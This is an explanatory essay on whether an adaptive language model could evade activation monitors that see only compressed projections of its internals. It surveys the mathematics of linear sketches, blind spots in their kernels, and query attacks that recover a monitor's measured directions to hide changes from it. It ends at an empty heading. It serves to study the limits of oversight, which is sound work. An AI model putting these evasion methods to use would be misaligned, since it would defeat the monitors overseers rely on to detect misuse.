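# Can an adaptive model evade monitors that see only compressed projections of its internals?

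## What a compressed monitor can and cannot see

Activation monitoring supervises a large language model by inspecting the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read all its inputs and outputs, which can be precise but adds computation and delay at every step. An activation monitor avoids most of this overhead because the model has to compute its internal numbers anyway to produce the next word. Developers already use such monitors on commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to monitors for cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

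Nearly all of these monitors compress what they read. The model computes thousands of numbers for each word, and the monitor's output depends on only a few dozen of them, or on one. Compression discards information, so some changes inside the model don't affect the monitor's reading. Computer scientists who study linear sketches, a family of compression methods first developed for summarising large streams of data, have worked out in some detail what happens when someone chooses inputs to exploit the discarded information. Their results are relevant to AI systems because a model, or a person using or training one, might adapt to a monitor until the harmful part of the computation no longer affects its reading.

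### Activations and three ways to compress them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a vector of d numbers, called its activation at that layer. The layer adds its result to this vector and passes it on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector as h and calls d the model's hidden dimension. In a model with d = 4096 and 32 layers, a common size among small open models, one token produces 131,072 of these numbers, and a thousand-token conversation produces about 131 million.

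The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It has one fixed weight for each entry of the activation, and its score is the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. Developers fit the weights to labelled examples of harmless and harmful text. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the monitor adds a constant to the score, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold. To judge a whole prompt, the probe averages its scores over all the tokens. Because the score is linear, this average equals the score of the average activation. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, the probe reduces about four million numbers at the chosen layer to one.

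A random projection keeps k numbers instead of one. Each is again a weighted sum of the entries of h, but the weights are random and don't depend on any particular property of the text. The projection is meant to preserve geometry, so two activations that lie far apart should have projections that lie far apart too.

A compressed log puts such numbers in storage. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, apply a random projection to activations and keep the result, an activation fingerprint, alongside the text. An auditor can later run a trusted copy of the model on the same text, recompute the activations, project them with the same weights and compare. This rerun goes by the name of replay. Logs of this general kind take up 5 to 20 bytes per token, whereas a single activation with 4096 entries takes 8,192 bytes at the usual two bytes per entry. (Not every log is a projection. Some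 keep the positions and values of the largest entries instead, which is not a linear operation.)

### Linear sketches and their blind spots

Let A be a matrix with k rows and d columns, where k is smaller than d. The linear sketch, or projection, of a vector v is the product Av. Each of its k numbers is a weighted sum of v's entries, with the weights given by one row of A. A linear probe is the case k = 1. In *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, Cohen and Stemmer (2026) call whatever turns the sketch into an answer, such as an alarm or an estimate, the responder. The responder can be as complex as its designer likes, but the only information it receives about v is Av.

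Suppose the log holds Ah and replay produces Ah′. Subtracting the second from the first gives A(h − h′), the sketch of the discrepancy between the two activations. To find out how large the discrepancy is, the auditor needs to estimate the length of a vector from its sketch. Length here means the Euclidean norm ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The theory of sketches has its sharpest results on this task.

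A sketch Av keeps the part of a vector v that lies in the row space of A and loses the part that lies in the kernel. The row space consists of all sums of multiples of A's rows, and the kernel consists of every vector z with Az = 0. Each vector v splits in exactly one way into a part r in the row space and a part z in the kernel, and the two parts are at right angles. Since Az = 0, v and r have the same sketch. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) states the consequence that the answer to a query depends only on the query's projection onto the row space. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖v‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖z‖². The sketch therefore determines r and shows that v is at least as long as r, but it sets no upper limit on the length of v, because z could be any size.

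The kernel is the monitor's blind spot, because adding any vector in it to an activation leaves the sketch unchanged. The k rows span a row space of at most k dimensions, and the dimensions of the row space and the kernel add up to d, so the kernel has at least d − k dimensions. With d = 4096 and k = 32, that is at least 4064 dimensions, more than 99 per cent of the total. For a linear probe, where k = 1, it is at least 4095. This lower bound holds whether the rows are trained or random. Removing the blind spot requires at least d measurements, which would no longer compress the activation.

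For example, with d = 4 and a single row s = (1, 1, −1, 1), the vector x = (1, −1, 0, 0) has the sketch 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0, although its length is √2. The activation h = (3, 1, 2, 0) has the sketch 3 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. Adding x to h gives (4, 0, 2, 0), whose sketch is still 2. Adding 100x to h instead gives (103, −99, 2, 0), a much larger vector whose sketch is also 2.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) reaches the general conclusion through a thought experiment. Someone who knows a nonzero kernel vector tosses a coin and submits either that vector or the vector of all zeros. Both have the sketch 0, so the responder sees the same k numbers either way. Only one of the vectors has length zero, so no estimate of the length can be right for both to within any fixed percentage, even with unlimited computing power.

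Many monitors in use are more elaborate than a weighted sum, but the added complexity mostly doesn't help them detect changes that the projection removes. The monitor that Alfano and colleagues built rescales each activation to a standard size, projects it into a smaller space, and only then applies non-linear functions and a memory of earlier tokens. The later steps cannot recover what the projection has dropped. The rescaling does let the monitor detect some kernel changes, because adding a kernel vector that lengthens the activation shrinks everything else in proportion. Kernel changes that keep the activation's length the same still go undetected at that layer, and they form a set with only one dimension fewer than the kernel.

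A probe for cyber misuse should ignore most of what an activation carries, because the activation includes whatever the model needs to predict the next token, such as grammar, topic and style. The probe's blind spot of 4095 dimensions is a problem only if the property it looks for can be present without showing up in the remaining one. A log has to meet a stricter standard, because the auditor wants to catch any sizeable discrepancy, whatever its direction.

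### Why random projections work for inputs fixed in advance

Random projections work despite a blind spot of this size because a random row space captures a predictable share of any vector chosen beforehand. A random subspace of k dimensions captures on average a fraction k/d of the vector's squared length, which is 1/128 when k = 32 and d = 4096. Multiplying the projection by √128, or about 11.3, corrects for the loss and gives roughly the original length.

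The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. In the form that Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, call distributional, one first picks an error ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1/2. There is then a way of drawing A at random, with a number of rows k proportional to ε⁻² log(1/δ), such that for every fixed vector u

Pr( | ‖Au‖ − ‖u‖ | > ε‖u‖ ) < δ.

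In words, the length of the sketch differs from the true length by more than a fraction ε with probability less than δ. The dimension d does not appear in the formula for k, so longer vectors do not require longer sketches, but greater accuracy does. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) shows that for small ε and δ any method needs at least about 4ε⁻² ln(1/δ) rows, where ε is now the error in the squared length. Keeping that error within 10 per cent, with a failure probability of one in a thousand, takes about 2,760 rows, two thirds of 4096. A monitor that keeps 32 numbers has much coarser estimates.

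The probability in the lemma is over the random draw of A, with the vector u fixed beforehand. If each of N fixed vectors fails with probability below δ, the probability that any of them fails is below Nδ. A set of N points has N(N − 1)/2 pairwise distances, and *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) notes that setting δ below the reciprocal of that number leaves a positive probability that one matrix preserves them all. Since δ falls exponentially as k grows, even a modest sketch can handle a very large number of vectors, provided they are fixed before the matrix is drawn.

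### Where the guarantee lapses

A one-row estimator shows both the guarantee and its limit. Alon, Matias and Szegedy, in *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, showed how to approximate a statistic equivalent to the squared length of a vector while storing very little, and their method is now known by their initials as the AMS sketch. One draws a vector s whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal chance, keeps the single number s·x, and uses its square as an estimate of ‖x‖². Multiplying out the square gives

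(s·x)² = Σ xᵢ² + Σ sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. If x does not depend on s, each product sᵢsⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so the second sum averages to zero and what remains is ‖x‖².

For example, if x = (1, −1, 0, 0), then s·x = s₁ − s₂, which is 0 for half of all sign vectors and ±2 for the other half. The square is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the average is 2, the correct squared length. Neither value is correct on its own, which is why the full AMS sketch averages over many independent rows. With k rows, the typical relative error in the squared length is at most √(2/k), or 25 per cent for k = 32.

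Now suppose that someone chooses x after learning that s = (1, 1, −1, 1). Choosing x = (1, −1, 0, 0) makes the estimate 0. Choosing x = s makes it 4² = 16, although the true squared length is 4. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) uses the second kind of choice, where every xᵢ has the same sign as sᵢ, to show where the classical argument fails. The products sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ are then all positive, so they no longer cancel. In 4096 dimensions, choosing x = s overstates the squared length by a factor of 4096. A monitor that raises an alarm when a discrepancy looks large would raise a false alarm on an overestimate and miss a vector in the kernel, such as (1, −1, 0, 0).

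An AMS sketch of realistic size might have 32 rows and d = 4096. A vector with 1 in the first position, −1 in the second and zeros elsewhere lands in this sketch's blind spot only if the first two signs agree in every row, which has a probability of 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion. There are 8,386,560 ways to choose two positions for the 1 and the −1, and the chance that any of the resulting vectors lands in the blind spot is still only about one in 500. Vectors listed before the random draw of the matrix will therefore almost certainly fall outside the blind spot. But the blind spot is the matrix's kernel, which always has at least 4064 dimensions, so anyone who sees the matrix before choosing a vector can choose one inside it.

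Hardt and Woodruff describe the distinction as one between "for each" and "for all" guarantees. Under a "for each" guarantee, a random matrix will probably work for any given input, while under a "for all" guarantee, one matrix works for every input at once. The dimension count rules out a "for all" guarantee for estimating length from fewer than d measurements, so short sketches can only have a "for each" guarantee, which requires that the input not depend on the matrix.

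### Adaptive queries and two kinds of adversary

An adaptive query is an input that its sender chooses after seeing the answers to earlier inputs. Because those answers depend on the matrix A, the new input can depend on A too, even if no one has seen A.

Woodruff and Zhou formalise this as a game between an algorithm and an adversary. In each round, the adversary picks an input based on everything it has observed so far, then the algorithm updates its stored data and gives an answer. The adversary wins if any answer is wrong. A black-box adversary sees only the answers. A white-box adversary also sees the algorithm's stored data and its random choices, which for a sketch means the matrix A.

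An adversary in the mathematical sense need not be malicious. Hardt and Woodruff mention a grocery store that estimates its best-selling items from a sketch of its transactions and adjusts its stock accordingly. The new stock changes what customers buy, so later transactions depend on the sketch. Woodruff and Zhou make the same point about recommendation systems, whose suggestions influence the clicks they later learn from. Any process that uses a language model monitor's verdicts to decide what happens next could create the same kind of dependence, even if no one intended it.

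A white-box adversary can easily find a vector in the blind spot. The condition Az = 0 is a system of k linear equations in d unknowns, and with 32 equations and 4096 unknowns, Gaussian elimination finds solutions immediately. If the inputs have to be whole numbers of limited size, the adversary must find a short whole-number solution. Woodruff and Zhou use the presumed difficulty of a problem of that kind to build algorithms that stay reliable against white-box adversaries with limited computing power. A language model user is also more restricted than the adversary in the game, who may submit any vector, because the user submits text and the activations follow from it.

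In the black-box case, a single answer, perhaps only an alarm or its absence, reveals very little about a matrix with 32 × 4096 = 131,072 entries, and a responder can make its answers less precise to reveal even less. Cohen and Stemmer report that, at a fixed accuracy, a sketch can correctly answer a number of non-adaptive queries exponential in k, but that roughly k² adaptive queries are enough to force errors, even if the responder has unlimited computing power. Blind spots exist as a matter of arithmetic, so the open questions for any particular monitor are whether somebody can find them, who is in a position to try, and how much feedback from the monitor they would need.

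## How a sketch's answers reveal its blind spot

Almost every length estimate computed from a sketch is slightly wrong, and the error depends on the hidden matrix A. The estimate is too high when more of the input than usual lies in A's row space, and too low when more than usual lies in its kernel. People who choose their own inputs know the true lengths, so they can compare them with the estimates to work out which directions the sketch measures. Learning the row space also reveals the blind spot. Researchers call this procedure an attack.

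### An attack on the standard estimator

The standard estimator is the AMS sketch, which averages the squared results from k rows of random signs. Dividing every row by √k turns the average into a plain sum of squares, so the estimate for an input x is Q(x) = ‖Ax‖². Woodruff and Zhou present an attack that works on any estimator of this form. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The attacker picks a vector x of random signs, asks for the estimates of x, of each eᵢ and of each x + eᵢ, and computes

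yᵢ = ½ ( Q(x + eᵢ) − Q(x) − Q(eᵢ) ).

If the estimates were exact, yᵢ would equal xᵢ, which the attacker already knows, because the true squared length of x + eᵢ is ‖x‖² + 2xᵢ + 1. With estimates from a sketch, the same expansion gives yᵢ = (Ax)·(Aeᵢ), and any difference between yᵢ and xᵢ comes from the sketch's errors. The yᵢ form the vector y = AᵀAx, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. This vector is a sum of multiples of A's rows, so it lies in the row space.

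In a small example of the attack, d = 4, k = 2, the hidden rows are (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), and x = (1, 1, 1, 1). The attacker sees only the estimates, each of which is the average of the two squared sums.

| Input | First sum | Second sum | Estimate | True squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| each eᵢ | ±1 | ±1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + e₁ = (2, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
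| x + e₂ = (1, 2, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| x + e₃ = (1, 1, 2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| x + e₄ = (1, 1, 1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

The formula gives y₁ = ½(9 − 4 − 1) = 2 and likewise y₂ = 0, y₃ = 0 and y₄ = 2. The vector y = (2, 0, 0, 2) is the sum of the two hidden rows. Its estimate is 16, twice its true squared length of 8. Subtracting half of y from x leaves (0, 1, 1, 0). Both sums are zero for this vector, so its estimate is 0, although its true squared length is 2. Nine answers were enough to find this vector in the blind spot, and none was off by more than 29 per cent.

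Subtracting exactly half of y works here because the two rows are at right angles and equally long. For a general matrix, Woodruff and Zhou have the attacker submit x + y. They prove that, with constant probability, the estimator's answer for x, y or x + y is wrong by more than a fixed percentage. Repeating the attack a few times makes success very likely. The attacker can also set all but the first Ck entries of every input to zero, where C is a constant, so the number of queries is proportional to k and doesn't depend on d. Only the last two queries, y and x + y, depend on earlier answers.

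Attacks with a linear number of queries date from 2020, when Cherapanamjeri and Nelson published one and Ben-Eliezer and colleagues another. The second, which Woodruff and Zhou retell, gets by with much cruder information. The attacker starts from a vector whose first entry is C√k, for a large constant C, and whose other entries are zero. They then go through the remaining positions one at a time, add 1 to the entry and check whether the estimate has risen by more or less than 1, which is the true increase. A smaller rise means that, in the sketch, the new entry partly cancels what was there before, and in that case the attacker adds 1 again. (A coin toss settles exact ties.)

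The entries only grow, so the true squared length never drops below its starting value of C²k. But the estimate drifts downwards. If the estimate is q, its average change at the next position is at most 5/2 − √(q/2k). With C = 10, it starts at 100k and falls by at least 4.5 on average at the first step. After a number of steps proportional to k, the estimate is less than half the true value with probability at least 9/10.

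An attack that works against every sketch can't use far fewer than a linear number of queries. Woodruff and Zhou show that a sketch whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution withstands a number of adaptive queries proportional to k, even if the attacker sees the whole vector Ax each time. After t queries, the attacker knows how A acts on the t-dimensional space their inputs span, but nothing about how it acts at right angles to that space. If t is a small enough fraction of k, a random matrix like this preserves the length of every vector in that space, so this knowledge doesn't help the attacker. The part of A that acts on any new component of the next input is independent of that component, as it would be for an input fixed in advance.

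The first attack needs precise answers because it relies on differences of a few units between estimates that grow in proportion to k. For large k, a responder could hide these differences by rounding its answers to the nearest per cent. It could also add noise, or report only whether the length exceeds a threshold. This leaves open whether some responder, however elaborate, can stay accurate indefinitely.

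### The gap-norm task and the theorem

Hardt and Woodruff proved in 2013 that no responder can. They considered the gap-norm task, which demands very little accuracy and reveals only one bit per answer. The responder must answer 0 if the length of x is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least B. Either answer is correct in between. If B = 1,000, the responder only has to tell vectors of length 1 from vectors a thousand times as long. Any responder that can estimate lengths even roughly can do this task, so an attack on the task also works against rough estimates.

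The theorem assumes that the factor B is at least 8 and grows no faster than some power of d, and that the matrix A has k rows, with d at least k + 90 log(Bk). It also assumes that the responder is a function f that answers 0 or 1 and depends on x only through the projection of x onto the row space of A. Under these conditions, a randomised algorithm that sees only the answers can find, with probability at least 9/10, a distribution of inputs on which f is unreliable, meaning that a moderate number of further draws will probably include a wrong answer. Its number of queries and running time are polynomial in B and k. In a second version of the theorem, an algorithm finds, with probability 1/3, a distribution on which f is wrong at least a third of the time.

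The second condition is easy to meet even for very large sketches. With d = 4096, B = 8 and a natural logarithm, it holds for every k up to about 3,180. For longer vectors, k can be an even larger fraction of d, because the required gap between them grows only logarithmically. The theorem therefore covers nearly every sketch size smaller than the full vector.

Hardt and Woodruff also extend the result to other tasks. The sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the largest of those values, each differ from the Euclidean length by a factor of at most √d. Since B can be any fixed power of d, the theorem also rules out robust estimates of these two measures. Another corollary covers sketches that recover an approximate copy of the vector, with an error at most C times the length left after removing the largest entry. No sketch can keep doing this on adaptive inputs if k is small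 compared with d/C².

### Why accurate answers must correlate with the row space

The proof starts with inputs whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Such an input g is equally likely to point in any direction, so the direction of its row-space part r carries no information about σ². The responder can learn about σ² only from the squared length s = ‖r‖², which averages kσ². It has to answer 0 when σ² is small and 1 when σ² is large. At some scale in between, it answers 1 to some inputs and 0 to others.

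Suppose k = 32, d = 4096 and σ² = 1, and the responder answers 1 whenever s exceeds its average of 32. This happens for 47 per cent of inputs, and among these s averages 38.8, which is 21 per cent above its overall average. The kernel part of these inputs has an average squared length of 4064, the same as for all inputs, because it does not affect the answer. So among inputs that receive a 1, the average squared component is about 1.21 along a direction in the row space and 1.00 along a direction in the kernel.

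A responder that doesn't use a threshold could answer 1 for a scattered set of values of s, chosen so that the inputs it answers with 1 show no excess at a particular scale. Hardt and Woodruff's conditional expectation lemma, the central step of the proof, proves that no accurate responder can do this at every scale at once.

At a given scale, the average of s is τ = kσ², and h(s) is the probability that the responder answers 1 when it sees s. The average of (s − τ)h(s) is positive when the inputs answered 1 have an excess in the row space. Hardt and Woodruff sum this average over all scales from τ = k to τ = Bk and look at how much each value of s contributes. If the responder always answered 1, the total would be zero, since s averages τ at every scale. Every value of s up to Bk/2 would then contribute a negative amount, and the positive contributions would all come from larger values.

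An accurate responder has to answer 1 for nearly all values of s between Bk/2 and 2Bk, which preserves practically all of the positive contributions. It also has to answer 0 for nearly all values below 2k, and this removes negative contributions worth about k/3. Between 2k and Bk/2 the responder is free, but the contributions there are negative, so the worst it can do is answer 1 throughout, as in the case where the total was zero. Whatever it does, the total is at least k/4. The scales cover a range shorter than Bk, so at least one of them satisfies

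(average of s among inputs answered 1) ≥ τ + 1/(4B).

At that scale, the responder also answers 1 with probability at least 1/(40B²k), so the attacker can collect inputs that get this answer without waiting too long. For B = 8, the guaranteed excess is only 1/32, compared with 6.8 in the threshold example. But every accurate responder has this excess, and an attacker can detect it by averaging over enough inputs.

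### Rebuilding the row space round by round

To turn this slight excess into a direction, the attacker tries several scales and keeps the inputs that received a 1. Averaging these inputs may not reveal a direction, because g and −g are equally likely and cancel if the responder treats them alike. The attacker instead looks for the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v·g)² over the inputs kept, which is the top singular vector of the matrix with those inputs as its rows. In the threshold example, the average would be 1.21 for a v in the row space and 1.00 for a v in the kernel, so with enough inputs the maximising v lies almost entirely in the row space.

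The proof is generous about what counts as enough. The attack as Hardt and Woodruff write it down draws a number of inputs at each scale that grows with the eleventh power of the dimension and the thirteenth power of B. They wanted to show that a polynomial number suffices and did not try to find the smallest one. (Later work brought the count down to roughly k².)

One direction of the row space is not enough to break the sketch, because the responder may have used only a few of its rows so far and can switch to the others. In the next round, the attacker draws random inputs perpendicular to v. For these inputs, the sketch carries almost no information in the direction v, so it behaves like a sketch with k − 1 rows. The lemma applies again and yields a second direction, and the attacker repeats the process.

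Each direction is only approximately right, and a responder with full knowledge of A might try to exploit the small errors. To prevent this, the attacker adds normally distributed noise with variance 1/4 to every entry of every input. The noise is large enough to hide the errors, so what the responder sees is statistically almost the same as if the attacker had found directions lying exactly in the row space.

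If the responder makes noticeable errors at some scale during a round, the attacker has found a distribution on which the responder is unreliable and can stop. If the responder stays accurate, the lemma guarantees another direction. After k directions, the attacker has reconstructed nearly all of the row space, and the next inputs lie almost entirely in the kernel, apart from the added noise. The sketches of both short and long inputs then contain only that noise, so the responder can't tell short inputs from long ones and must get at least one kind wrong.

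The attack needs many rounds. Hardt and Woodruff observe that if an attacker used far fewer than k/log k rounds, the responder could divide its rows into blocks and answer each round from a new block. With random rows, the queries in each round would then be chosen without any knowledge of the block used to answer them, and breaking that block would take more than any polynomial number of queries.

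### Why a more powerful responder fails too

The proof assumes only that the responder's answers depend on x only through its projection onto a fixed row space, and that they are accurate on most random inputs. It therefore applies whether the responder uses a threshold, a neural network that reads Ax, or an exhaustive search over all vectors consistent with Ax.

The attacker, by contrast, needs only modest computing power. Cryptography often protects a secret by making it take too much computation to find. Hardt and Woodruff point out that no method of this kind can protect the matrix of a fixed linear sketch, because the attack runs in polynomial time.

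Randomised answers don't prevent the failure either. The attack practically never submits the same input twice, so the responder might as well have tossed its coins for every possible input in advance. That would make it a deterministic function, to which the theorem applies. Hardt and Woodruff also allow the responder to switch to a new answering rule in every round, with full knowledge of the subspace the attacker is currently using. The proof still holds because the row space stays the same.

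Differential privacy is a set of techniques for adding noise so that answers reveal little about the data behind them, in this case the matrix. It cannot support an arbitrary polynomial number of gap-norm answers. If the answers kept the matrix private, later inputs would be nearly independent of it and the sketch would stay accurate, which contradicts the theorem. By contrast, researchers had already used differential privacy to answer a nearly exponential number of adaptive counting queries, which ask how many records in a database have some property.

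The same reasoning explains why a sketch with almost d rows is hardly safer than a short one. At the end of the attack, the inputs vary freely only in the d − k dimensions of the kernel. The attacker needs all of the polynomially many inputs it draws to have roughly their intended lengths. The squared length of a random vector is a sum over its dimensions, and the chance that it strays far from its average shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. It is therefore enough for d − k to be proportional to log(Bk).

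### Inputs made of whole numbers

Hardt and Woodruff's attack submits vectors of arbitrary real numbers, whereas data streams usually consist of counts. For whole numbers, even the argument from dimensions needs care. Consider vectors of four digits between 0 and 9 and a sketch with the single row (1, 10, 100, 1000). The vector (3, 1, 2, 0) has the sketch 213, and reading 0213 from right to left gives back all four entries. The kernel contains vectors such as (10, −1, 0, 0), but two digits between 0 and 9 can't differ by 10, so one measurement identifies every permitted input.

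This trick only shifts the storage into larger numbers, since a vector with d digits needs a row with entries up to 10^(d−1). *Lifting Linear Sketches* rules it out by requiring the entries of both the matrix and the input to be whole numbers no larger than a fixed power of d. Under that restriction, the attack works again on any sketch with k rows, even if k is close to d. With a number of queries polynomial in k and log d, it finds a whole-number vector whose length the sketch gets wrong by more than a factor of B. This settled the open question of whether any linear sketch can robustly estimate lengths in streams with additions and deletions while using little memory.

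Rounding destroys the symmetry that the original proof depends on. A normal distribution over vectors looks the same from every direction, but one restricted to whole-number vectors does not, so the direction of a vector's sketch might reveal something about the vector's length. The new proof approximately restores the symmetry by using very wide discrete normal distributions, which assign bell-shaped probabilities to whole-number vectors. It also adds up to three times as many rows as the sketch already had, so that the kernel contains enough short whole-number vectors to smooth out the effect of the grid. Extra rows can only help the responder, so an attack that defeats the enlarged sketch also defeats the original.

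After these steps, the sketch of a random whole-number vector, with a little smoothing noise added, has almost the same distribution as the sketch of a real-valued one. The conditional expectation lemma therefore also holds for whole-number vectors. If some whole-number sketch avoided the correlation, a real-valued sketch that rounded its measurements to the grid and passed them on would avoid it too, which contradicts the original lemma.

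### Counting distinct elements

Sketches are also commonly used to count the non-zero entries of a vector, for example to count how many different addresses have sent traffic to a network. The attack on lengths does not transfer to this task, because it relies on length doubling when the vector is doubled, and the number of non-zero entries stays the same. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a different attack in *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches*. The responder again has an easy task, which is to distinguish vectors with a small fraction of non-zero entries from vectors with a clearly larger fraction.

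The attack exploits the way a sketch can preserve some entries much better than others. If one row of A is zero everywhere except in position i, the sketch reveals xᵢ exactly, but it reveals very little about xᵢ if position i only appears in sums over many entries. For inputs fixed in advance, a sketch can work well by preserving a few randomly chosen entries and measuring what fraction of them are non-zero, as an opinion poll does. The attacker tries to find these entries and sets them to zero in all later inputs, which leaves part of the sketch with nothing to measure.

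In the extreme case, a sketch stores only k entries of the input, from secret positions. The answers must still correlate with what the sketch measures. Suppose it stores nine entries, each entry of the input is non-zero with probability one half, and the responder answers 1 when at least five of the nine are non-zero. Among inputs that receive a 1, a stored entry is non-zero 64 per cent of the time, while any other entry is non-zero 50 per cent of the time. Gribelyuk and colleagues use interactive fingerprinting codes to find the stored positions reliably against any responder. These codes are sequences of random inputs that make this kind of correlation accumulate over many answers.

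Once the significant entries are gone, the attacker needs inputs that have very different numbers of non-zero entries but nearly the same sketch. Woodruff and Zhou describe such a pair for real-valued vectors. In the first kind of input, every entry comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. In the second, each entry is zero with probability, for example, 3/4, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with variance 4. Every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 in both kinds. When the sketch mixes many entries and none of them dominates, the sums look almost identical, although the first kind has about four times as many non-zero entries.

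The attack takes about k⁸ queries for whole-number inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about k³ for arithmetic modulo a prime. For real-valued inputs, the number of queries is polynomial in k if the determinants of the square blocks within A are either zero or not too close to zero, which is true of the sketches used in practice. Even when k is only 32, k⁸ is about 1.1 trillion, so the whole-number result shows that such sketches must fail eventually but is less informative about how soon.

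### Algorithms outside the theorems

These results all concern linear sketches. They don't cover algorithms whose stored data depend non-linearly on the input, and some of those algorithms do better. Woodruff and Zhou present one that keeps estimating squared lengths accurately under adaptive additions and deletions, with memory that grows only as a power of log d.

The theorems also assume that the row space never changes. Drawing a new matrix makes what the attacker has learned about the old one useless, and researchers who ran into the problem before 2013 often did this. A variant called sketch switching maintains several independent sketches of the same data from the start. The algorithm repeats its last answer until the active sketch shows a noticeable change, then gives a new answer and switches to the next sketch. If entries can only grow, the length can increase by a given percentage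 only a logarithmic number of times, so a small number of sketches is enough. If entries can also shrink, the length may rise or fall noticeably at every step, using up a sketch each time.

Replacing the matrix also requires access to the original data. Hardt and Woodruff note that a system that has discarded x and kept only the sketch Ax cannot compute the new sketch A′x.

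## How many answers a fixed sketch can safely give

A system that cannot replace its matrix can answer at most roughly k² adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy. A responder that carefully hides its matrix can already answer about that many, so there is little room for improvement.

### Hiding the matrix with private answers

Suppose a sketch has k = 10,000 rows and its responder must estimate lengths to within a fraction α = 0.1. For an input fixed in advance, about 1/α² = 100 rows are enough. (This count and those that follow leave out constants and logarithmic factors.) The responder can therefore split its rows into 100 blocks, each a small sketch, and answer each query from an unused block. The blocks run out after 100 answers, or α²k in general.

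Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, showed how a responder can use every block for every answer. Their method gives a precise form to the idea that an answer should reveal little. Let S be a database and S′ the same database with one record changed. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

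Pr( M(S) ∈ T ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(S′) ∈ T ) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the output hardly depends on any single record. Here the records are the random numbers that define the blocks, rather than the usual data about people, so the attacker would see much the same answers if any one block had different random numbers.

For each query, every block produces an estimate, and the responder returns a private median, which is a randomly chosen value near the middle of the list. Suppose an attacker has used earlier answers to choose an input x. A newly drawn block would be independent of x and would estimate x's length accurately with probability at least 9/10. The existing blocks might do worse, because the earlier answers depended on them. But when a private algorithm selects a property after looking at a random sample, the share of the sample with that property is, with high probability, within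 10ε of the expected share among new draws. Here the sample is the set of existing blocks, and the property is being accurate for x. With ε = 1/100, at least 80 per cent of the existing blocks are therefore accurate for x. The median is then accurate too, even if the random choice misses the exact middle by a few places.

Privacy weakens with each answer. If each answer is private with parameter ε₀, the parameter for Q answers together is about ε₀√Q, because the small leaks partly cancel. To keep the total fixed, the responder must set ε₀ proportional to 1/√Q. The private median then misses the middle by about 1/ε₀ places, or about √Q. This error is harmless as long as √Q is small compared with the number of blocks, so Q can grow to roughly the square of that number. With 100 blocks, the responder can give roughly 10,000 answers instead of 100. In general, there are α²k blocks, so the limit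 is roughly α⁴k² answers.

Hassidim and colleagues designed their algorithm for data streams. Like sketch switching, it repeats its last answer until the correct answer has noticeably changed. It detects the change with a noisy count of the blocks that still agree with that last answer. This check uses a fixed amount of the privacy budget regardless of the number of queries, and the algorithm needs only about the square root of the number of sketches that switching needs.

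Random subsampling can also reach a quadratic number of answers, without added noise. Blanc (2023) proved in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that answers remain representative if each one depends on a random subsample of the data and is only a few bits long. For a sketch, this means picking some of the blocks at random for each query and returning a coarse estimate. Most blocks then have no influence on a given answer, and the attacker doesn't know which ones do.

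### The rows as a statistical sample

Blanc's theorem comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what goes wrong when researchers keep asking new questions of the same data. An analyst with the records of 100 patients might test 1,000 irrelevant traits, keep those that happen to be slightly more common among patients who recovered, and combine them into a score. The score will predict recovery well for these 100 patients and not at all for anyone else. Each test was harmless on its own, but the analyst built the score from results that reflected chance patterns in this sample.

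In a sketch, the rows are the sample, and the population is all the rows the designer might have drawn. Cohen and Stemmer turn this comparison into a proof. If the entries of a row are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, its product with v is normal with standard deviation ‖v‖. To test whether v is longer than L, the responder can count the rows whose product with v exceeds L in absolute value. In the population, the share of such rows is 31.7 per cent if v has length L and 36.3 per cent if it has length 1.1L. A method that estimates population shares to within two percentage points, even for adaptive questions, can therefore tell these lengths apart. The sketch needs as many rows as the sample size that method requires.

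A vector in the blind spot is an extreme case of overfitting. Its product with every actual row is zero, so none of these products exceeds the vector's length, L. With newly drawn rows, almost a third of the products would exceed L in absolute value.

The comparison also suggested that the quadratic guarantee might be close to the best possible. Researchers had already found attacks on adaptive data analysis that use a number of queries quadratic in the sample size. But those attacks used artificial inputs built from fingerprinting codes, and Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking the Hashing Trick*, considered them unlikely to reveal much about practical systems with feedback.

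### Why about k² queries are enough

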